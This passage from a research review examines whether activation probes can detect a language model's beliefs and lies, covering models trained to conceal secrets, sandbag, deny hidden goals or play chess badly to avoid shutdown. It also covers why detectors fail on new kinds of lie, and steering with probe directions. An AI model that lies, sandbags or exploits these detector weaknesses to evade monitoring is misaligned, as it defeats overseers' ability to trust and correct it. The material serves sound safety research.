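- **Uniformity:** the same method can read it in every subject, without reversing the sign of the direction from one subject to the next.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe tracks truth. For example, a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could be as coherent as one that tracks "this is true". To test whether a model uses a representation, they imagine shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain, the representation probably guides its answers. Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe that does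 well on accuracy and fairly well on uniformity, but did not test whether the model uses what the probe detects.

The standards are less helpful for choosing between the assistant's beliefs and a persona's. When a model plays a Ptolemaic astronomer, the astronomer's beliefs can be perfectly coherent, and they predict the model's answers better than the facts do. Accuracy is the only standard they clearly fail. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy partly because true beliefs help explain why a model succeeds, but the model must give false answers to succeed in this role. They leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation.

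To study whether a persona changes what a model represents as true, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models the roles of historical figures. They compared falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as, for Darwin, the claim that an invisible aether carries light, with falsehoods the figure would have rejected. They scaled the probe scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 was the average for true ones.

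Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised truth-probe scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods the character would have believed. When challenged on such a claim, the model defended it 14% of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended 62% of the claims. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly, raised scores by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed those responsible.

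Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play mostly changes a model's output, not what the model represents as true. The comparison with emergent misalignment is loose because it uses different statements. Persona prompts still had some effect on the probe. For all 15 personas, it gave higher scores to falsehoods the figure would have believed than to other falsehoods.

The probe scores may also reflect a confounder. On Sturgeon and colleagues' scale, the falsehoods that the figures would have believed scored 0.43 after the ordinary fine-tuning, which implies about 0.38 before it, far above the average falsehood. They acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood, and a falsehood that many people once believed may well be more plausible to a model than an arbitrary one.

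The conclusion may also depend on the model. The chat-format probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on similar statements mostly tracked the facts on Llama, scoring 0.885 after the shared persona prompt, but scored only 0.215 on Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, the probe is more likely to be detecting whether the answer follows instructions than whether the model has adopted the persona's beliefs, because it scored 1.000 on the persona-belief test and 0.044 on the compliance test.

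## Can a probe tell when a model is lying?

A model's statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so a sincere mistake doesn't count. Even a true statement can be a lie. For example, a model lies if it wrongly believes that a medicine is dangerous but calls it safe because the prompt tells it to protect sales. Researchers usually identify a model's beliefs as von Klinski and colleagues do, by what it says consistently when it has no incentive to mislead.

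In everyday usage, lying also requires an intention to deceive, as Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?*, but most tests leave intention out because it is even harder to establish than belief. Deception is broader than lying. A model can mislead with true statements, omit an important fact, or do a task badly on purpose, and a perfect lie detector would miss all of these unless the model also said something it believed to be false. A model can also create a false belief without planning to, as a stick insect does when it fools predators, an example given by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda (2025).

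*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between lies that a reader can identify from the transcript and lies that a reader can't. If a tool reports that a program failed its tests and the model tells the user that it passed, the transcript is enough to identify the lie. But if two models deny having a hidden goal in the same words, one may be lying and the other honest. A probe would be most useful in the second case, where reliable labels are also hardest to get.

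### A probe trained on two instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that most later work uses for comparison. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Each training prompt instructs the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and a simple fact is then supplied as the model's reply. A logistic regression on the residual stream is trained to classify which instruction preceded the fact. The last five tokens of each fact are left out, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that makes the sentence true or false. Because the words are the same under both instructions, the probe has to detect the instruction's effect on the activations.

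Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on replies in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on a safety test (sandbagging), or deceived someone in a role-play. The AUROC was above 0.96, and the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones.

According to Cooney and colleagues, that detection rate is too high. They could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from the individual token scores in all the harmless replies. With a threshold set from the harmless replies' averages, the detection rate on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

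Replies of different lengths could produce such a gap. Suppose 980 harmless replies have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and another 20 have five tokens each, all high-scoring. The short replies contain 0.05% of the tokens, so they hardly affect a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed. But they are 2% of the replies, so a threshold that flags only 1% of replies has to be higher.

The recipe also transfers unevenly. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions from the MASK honesty benchmark, which pressure the model to misstate facts it can state correctly. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the poor scores come from poor transfer, not from a lack of information in the activations.

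Across the 2,000 probe variants the researchers trained, the pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer. Using the pair that did best on a few validation examples raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Using the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they picked the pairs using the test results. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. This is sensible for known risks, but it doesn't help with a kind of lie that nobody has anticipated.

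Probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play too, as we would expect if they detect the effect of an instruction. In confounder tests, von Klinski and colleagues also found that such probes respond to whether an answer obeys the prompt.

### When a model denies what it knows

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets. All the replies are on-policy and come from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B. Two of the datasets use versions of these models fine-tuned to lie. In one, the models know the user's gender but always deny knowing it, and in the other, they answer falsely when a trigger appears in the prompt.

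Kretschmar and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. On most of the datasets, probes trained on pairs of instructions did little better than chance. The table gives AUROCs for Llama from *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), which compared the benchmark's probe at layer 20 with one trained the same way at layer 40, the middle of the model.

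| Kind of lie | Lies / all replies | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game that encourages lying | 167 / 267 | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Following an instruction to deceive | 3,045 / 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| Concealing insider trading | 423 / 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 134 / 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous topic | 139 / 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.936 |

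Moving the probe to another layer lets it detect one kind of lie but makes it miss another, so a developer who tested only some of these datasets could easily choose the wrong layer.

The last row has the most extreme scores. In these replies, the model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations, and the opposite rule gets 0.084. The probe's 0.12 at layer 20 is close to 0.084, so the probe may simply give denials lower scores than claims of knowledge.

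The layer-40 probe's score of 0.936 is less impressive for the same reason. Among denials alone, the probe's AUROC is 0.593, and at the benchmark's threshold it flags none of the 139 lies. The lies score higher than most honest replies to the same kind of question, but not high enough to stand out from replies to ordinary instructions.

The best detector overall on Liars' Bench was a language model that read the transcripts, but it couldn't detect these denials either, because the transcripts don't show what information the tested model has. A probe trained on the benchmark's own examples could detect them.

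Some of the labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's multiple-choice answers to hazardous questions (the fourth row). The checking model disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the key is wrong, a model that gives a different answer may be telling the truth.

### The same words, honest and dishonest

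Al Zami and colleagues tried to improve on these probes with persona directions, which are built in much the same way as persona vectors. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, such as a spin doctor and a fact checker, and added four roles that deny knowing things they know, along with six honest counterparts. They then subtracted the honest group's average activation from the deceptive group's. This method requires no labelled lies. Over the five datasets in the table, the resulting direction's AUROC averaged 0.899 on Llama, compared with 0.778 for the ordinary probe at the same layer, but only 0.441 on Qwen.

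On denials of knowledge, the persona directions responded mostly to the wording of the reply. A direction built from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was still 0.910 because honest denials are rare in this dataset.

For a stricter test, Al Zami and colleagues kept only Llama's replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, while the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733. A random direction can presumably separate the lies from the honest denials to some extent by picking up the topic, because they respond to different questions.

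They then built a direction for whether the model knows the answer. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and used the same denial as the reply to every question. The direction is the difference between the averages for the two sets. On the identically worded replies, it scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, both above the range of the random directions, which ended at 0.755 for Mistral. It only just exceeded the range for Qwen and fell inside it for Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies.

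This is some evidence that the activations distinguish a false denial from an honest one, but the direction may instead detect a difference between the questions. The 60 answerable questions differ from the unanswerable ones in topic and form, and a classifier given only the text could tell them apart 95% of the time. The ordinary probe, trained on pairs of instructions, did about as well on Llama's identical replies, scoring 0.779.

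All of these detectors missed more than half of the lies at a strict threshold. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed each of six detectors to flag 1% of the honest replies in a dataset, the best result on any of the four models was 47% of the lies caught. Llama's knowledge direction caught 21%. These rates somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers set the threshold using honest replies from each test dataset, and a developer would often have to set it using other data.

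### Models trained to hide something

Models fine-tuned to lie are hard to use to test probes because they may not be lying. A model may have come to believe the false statement or learned to repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven openly available families of such models and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to conceal. For example, one model trained to believe that every user is a woman still assumed that the user was a man in 23% of relevant replies.

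Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model mentions its secret in its written reasoning but denies it in its answers. Some fabricate citations on AI safety, some deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, and some believe they know the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For instance, when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, a model that believed the user was a woman chose feminine endings.

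They tested four detectors on these models and on prompted lies about trivia. The first is the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, the follow-up probe, is the "Did you lie?" probe that von Klinski and colleagues also tested. The third uses no activations and classifies the model from the probabilities of its answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is a language model that is given the reasoning as well as the answer. For both probes, the researchers picked whichever of three classifiers worked best on validation data. One of the three was a small neural network, so the probes were not always linear. The table gives median results for the first three detectors.

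| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy falls almost to chance even though its AUROC is still 0.75, so the threshold set on ordinary conversations is badly placed for these models. The follow-up probe has the same AUROC but keeps more of its accuracy, so threshold placement explains part of the difference between the two probes.

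The model that reads the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because they selected lies that are visible in the reasoning.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, they gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its prompt instead. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably explains its earlier failure. The Goldowsky-Dill probe stayed at 0.5, which is chance level, so it failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

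All four detectors tended to work better on prompted lies in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues didn't test whether this also holds for trained lies. They conclude that lie detectors might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

They also didn't train any model to evade the detectors. Cundy and Gleave reported in 2025 that training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector.

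### Fine-tuning the whole model as a detector

Lie detectors other than linear probes also have trouble with new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a report that Anthropic published on 21 August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues describe detectors made by fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contains a lie. These detectors can use everything the model computes, not just a weighted sum at one layer, but they still failed to generalize.

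The researchers collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, playing chess badly to avoid being shut down, and inventing a justification for an answer copied from a hint. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, hardly better than asking an untuned Gemma model whether the transcript contained a lie. Asking the much larger Qwen3-235B the same question gave 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning.

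Detectors transferred between kinds of deception that were superficially similar. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, another case of hiding an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the labelled lies may not be lies. A model that copies an answer from a hint and then justifies it may have no access to the real reason for its answer, and a model playing a press officer may temporarily believe what it says. About a quarter of their labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. But noisy labels alone can't explain the results, since the detectors did well on the types of lie they had been trained on. The detectors more likely learned what each setting looks like.

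Giving a detector more of the model's activations doesn't necessarily help either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, trained small neural networks on Liars' Bench with increasing access to the four models. Networks given one hidden layer did much better than those given only the replies and their probabilities, but adding more layers helped little. On new types of lie, extra access sometimes made the detector worse.

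### Better directions and more varied training

One possible remedy is to stop the probe from using directions that are likely to be specific to its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play scenarios as training data, they computed the first 100 principal components of the activations. For each component, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated how well that difference would carry over to other kinds of deception. They then trained a new probe on only the 19 components with the top rating.

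| Test | Ordinary probe | 19 selected components | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that conceals insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column shows how well a probe can do when researchers choose its components using labelled examples from the test scenario but still fit its weights on role-play alone. The training data therefore contained a direction that transfers well, but ordinary logistic regression didn't find it. The language model's ratings closed 78% of the gap for insider trading and only 25% for sandbagging. The components that the ordinary probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations. These results come from one small model and one training set.

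Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, instead used much more varied training data: 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, most of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" They paired honest and dishonest first answers with both "Yes" and "No", so a probe can't succeed by detecting only the original lie or only the word "No". It has to detect whether the final answer fits what came before. To probe a new transcript, they add a similar question and compare the scores for the two possible replies, which removes any effect of the context that raises both scores equally.

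Researchers compared logistic regressions averaged over several layers with three more complex probes, the largest of which is a small transformer that combines activations across layers and tokens. They tested the probes on agents that had received a harmless task and, in some runs, instructions for a hidden second task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions. On the larger models, the linear probe's AUROC was usually within 0.05 of the others', though on Kimi K3 it was 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two most complex probes. The probes were still improving when the researchers had used all their training data.

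The more demanding test used eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied both its real goal and goals it didn't have, so the wording of a denial did little to show whether it was a lie. The transformer probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms at maths. This clearly improves on the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their probes, although Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that were recognisable from the model's reasoning.

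The improvement may come more from asking the question than from the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" after the question about truthfulness. This simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe.

The eighth model's developers trained it to recommend a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false alarms. When a user of the free version asked, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal while it is serving free users. That is plausible, but one could give the same explanation for any lie a probe misses, so it needs evidence that doesn't come from the probe. If it is right, an auditor who questions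 a model in the wrong context will find nothing, however well the probe is designed.

### Mostly false alarms

Lies are probably rare in ordinary use, so most of the replies flagged by even a fairly good detector would be honest. Suppose a model writes one million replies and one in 1,000 is a lie. A probe that catches half the lies and has a false alarm rate of 1% would be slightly better than anything Al Zami and colleagues tested. It would catch 500 lies but also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 honest replies, so fewer than 5% of its 10,490 flags would be correct.

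The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one honest reply in 2,000, for half of the flags to be correct. Such a low rate is hard to measure. Liars' Bench uses 2,000 ordinary replies to set the threshold for Llama, so a rate of 0.05% would correspond to a single reply.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when the false alarm rate must be low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents that use tools under pressure, a linear probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only signs of falsification in the text, not information present only in Gemini's activations.

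A second, slower check makes false alarms much easier to tolerate. If a reviewer in the invented example confirms 90% of the real lies and clears 99% of the false alarms, 450 lies and about 100 honest replies remain flagged, so 82% of the final flags are correct. The reviewer reads only about 1% of all replies. But the second check needs some way to recognise a lie, and a transcript doesn't show whether the model is lying when it says "I do not know".

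### Probes for misuse

AI companies have also described using activation probes to detect users who want help with something dangerous. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was again a change in the data. Probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones, which are common in real use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a defence against prompts that get around a model's refusals, also uses activations. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, it combines several layers and scores the text as the model produces it.

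Probes suit this work because they use activations the model already computes, so they add very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise when a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real conversations that differed from the training data, the probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models used as monitors. The paper recommends using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a check that needs more computation.

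Misuse is probably easier to detect than lying. People can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for help with an attack, so developers can collect many reliable labels without knowing what the model believes. The model also has to infer what the user wants in order to reply, so its activations probably contain that information. The second check works better too, because a reviewer can read the request and judge it. Users have an incentive to disguise their requests, but developers can study the disguised prompts and add them to the training data. Developers may never find out which examples they missed when the label depends on a hidden belief.

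## Can the direction a probe finds be used to change what a model does?

If a probe's direction tracks truth, adding that direction to a model's activations might make the model more truthful. Steering replaces each activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets how much of it is added. Researchers measure the effect by comparing outputs with and without steering. For example, they measure how much steering raises the probability of a true answer relative to a false one, or have a judge model rate how strongly a text expresses some concept.

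A large enough push along the probe's direction changes almost any output, so researchers also have to measure side effects. They can check how much worse the model predicts ordinary text, how much its predictions on unrelated text change (measured by KL divergence), or whether its answers are still fluent and relevant.

### Shifting 48 attention heads

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which adds its own output to the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to choose which heads to shift. They paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, ran them through LLaMA-7B, and trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last token. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads, out of 1,024, with the most accurate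 probes at every token the model generated. The shift was 15 times the standard deviation of the head's output along the chosen direction, far outside its normal range.

Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always writing "I have no comment".

| Method | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Loss on web text |
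|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| Fine-tuning on truthful answers | 36.1% | 47.1% | 2.10 |
| Shifting the heads | 43.5% | 49.1% | 2.48 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | |
| Examples and shifting | 51.4% | 53.5% | |

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. The same shift also raised accuracy on three other sets of questions by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. But in LLaMA-7B, it increased loss enough to raise perplexity on web text by about 38%, and the share of informative answers fell from 97% to 89% (calculated from the first two columns). Putting examples in the prompt worked better than shifting the heads. The model's accuracy at ranking ready-made answers hardly changed (25.7% to 25.9%), so it is unclear how much the shift helped the model recover facts it knew.

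Li and colleagues used probes to choose which heads to change, but the probes' weights worked poorly as the direction of the change. In a separate comparison, the difference of means raised the main score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probes' weights raised it to only 34.8% and random directions to 31.2%. Marks and Tegmark later found the same ordering when they changed a model's judgments of Spanish translations. However, Li and colleagues used the best strength for each direction, and the difference of means disturbed predictions on ordinary text more than the probes' weights did (a KL divergence of 0.27, compared with 0.06). A fairer comparison would set the strengths so that each direction disturbed those predictions equally.

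### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

In the two-dimensional example used earlier to compare probes, the discriminant (0.5, 4) detected the property better than the mean difference (2, 1) because it relied mostly on the second coordinate, which had little noise. Suppose the model's later layers use only the first coordinate. A push of length 1 along the discriminant moves that coordinate by 0.12, while a push of the same length along the mean difference moves it by 0.89, about seven times as far.

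Pushing harder along the discriminant doesn't solve this. A push large enough to move the first coordinate by 2, the distance between the class means, also moves the second by 16, or 32 standard deviations. No ordinary text would produce such an activation. If later layers instead use only the second coordinate, pushing along the discriminant is about 2.2 times as effective. The labels used to train a probe don't show which coordinate later layers use.

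The weights are used to read the property from activations, whereas the mean difference is the average change in activations between examples without the property and examples with it. Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance recovers the mean difference: (4 × 0.5, 0.25 × 4) = (2, 1). To turn a typical negative example into a typical positive one, the natural first guess is to add the mean difference.

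### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and λI adds λ to the variance of every coordinate. A larger λ makes differences in variance matter less, so the direction approaches that of Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate. In the two-dimensional example τ is 2.125, and λ = τ gives (0.33, 0.42), whose angle is slightly more than halfway from that of (0.5, 4) to that of (2, 1).

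The experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with TruthfulQA answers for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. Each direction was used both to probe the model and to steer it. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability gap between the true answer and the most probable false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of words such as "great" over words such as "terrible" after a partial review followed by "Overall, the experience was". All the directions were compared at the strength that produced the same small KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences, so no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more.

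The last two columns of the table give the effect of steering at λ = τ as a share of the effect of the mean difference.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
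| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The best direction for steering was always closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. As a probe, the mean difference was mediocre, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89.

For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The figure of 1.30 for Gemma is misleading because matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the prompt, which cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19. The evidence for a separation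 between probing and steering is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly where steering works best.

They also repeated the test at ten depths in each model, with fewer directions. Directions closer to the mean difference tended to steer better in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference hardly steered at all. The 60 results are not independent, since they come from neighbouring layers of three models. At some of the later layers, steering for truthfulness had almost no effect (0.011 at layer 28 of LLaMA, compared with 0.333 at layer 14), so the ranking of directions there means little.

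Most of the pattern follows if only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the output. The effect is then proportional to the size of the push times its cosine with the mean difference. Near the probe end, that cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, while the limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. This calculation predicted where steering worked best in all six main combinations, but it underestimated the effects in Gemma.

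The directions in this family are computed from means and covariances, so the results may not apply exactly to trained logistic regressions. Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in probability, and raising the probability of the true answer doesn't always change which answer the model gives.

### Moving directions to another model

Sadeghi and Becker next transferred directions from one model to another. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text, without any labels for truth or sentiment. Because a push is a displacement, they could map it directly from model A to model B. A probe has to score B's activations, so they mapped those back to A and applied A's weights. This is equivalent to applying a single new set of weights to B's activations.

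Across 12 combinations of a concept, a source model and a target model, the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, which is 0.46 above chance, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of that margin has an AUROC of 0.89. The transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, a lower percentage than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

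This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the two percentages measure different things. An AUROC near 1 leaves little room for a difference to show, and on a scale without that ceiling the probe did better in only nine cases. The maps also fitted the truth and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

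### Admitting ignorance instead of correcting errors

Li and colleagues hoped to close the gap between what a model knows and what it writes. Sadeghi and Becker tested something close to this on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They gave each question to a model once in the ordinary way and sampled five more answers. They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and at most two samples repeated the first answer, and confident if at least four did. They pushed the models toward "unknown" using the difference in mean activations between questions the model never answered correctly and questions it answered correctly at least once.

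The push raised the share of uncertain errors that became abstentions, such as "I don't know", by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. For confident errors, the share rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. Random pushes with the same side effect raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, so the larger increases depended on the direction of the push.

Steering rarely helped the models find the right answer. Among errors where a correct answer had appeared in the samples, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while random pushes corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These figures are rough because each model had only 33 to 71 such questions. Steering toward "unknown" isn't designed to retrieve facts, so this doesn't directly test Li and colleagues' method.

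A probe can still help by deciding when to steer. Steering the model only on questions that a probe flagged kept 65%, 84% and 95% of the gain on uncertain errors, and reduced the share of correct answers lost to abstention from 7 to 2 points in LLaMA and from 3 to 0.8 in Qwen. Using the model's uncertainty about its first answer token instead of the probe gave broadly similar results, so deciding when to steer may not require the activations. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) also uses a sparse probe to detect when a model is about to misuse a tool, and a separately computed direction to correct it.

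### The same push on different prompts

Steering can raise the average margin for the desired answer while lowering it on many individual prompts. If it raises the margin by 3 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 2 on 40, the average still rises by 1. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at individual prompts. They used two-option questions about 40 behaviours, computed the mean difference at the answer token, and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the prompts.

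Whether the desired answer was option A or B explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that each was the desired answer equally often, but some behaviours were still easier to steer when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. Balancing the training data keeps the letter out of the average direction, but it doesn't make the model equally easy to steer toward either letter.

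Steering usually carried over to prompts with added instructions, but its effect was weaker, especially in Qwen. It carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is inconvenient because a developer would mostly want to steer a model toward behaviour it doesn't already show.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* followed this up on 36 of these behaviours in the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were further apart along the mean difference. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave different directions that worked about equally well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that measures of separation predict steerability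 in several model families, after accounting for major confounders.

Behaviours whose classes are well separated along the mean difference tend to be easier to steer than those whose classes overlap. This is consistent with the finding that directions good for detection can be poor for steering, because that finding compares different directions for the same behaviour. Moving away from the mean difference to improve detection can still weaken steering.

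*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on open-ended text. A language model wrote examples of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers then steered two Gemma 2 models as they answered ordinary requests. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an unreadable answer gets 0 even if it is full of the concept. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

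| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder unit | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The methods in the first two rows are indistinguishable as detectors, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well as the other. The third method steers much better because its training includes the effect on the model's output. Choosing autoencoder units by how well they detected the concept improved detection to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. None of the directions steered as well as asking for the concept in the prompt.

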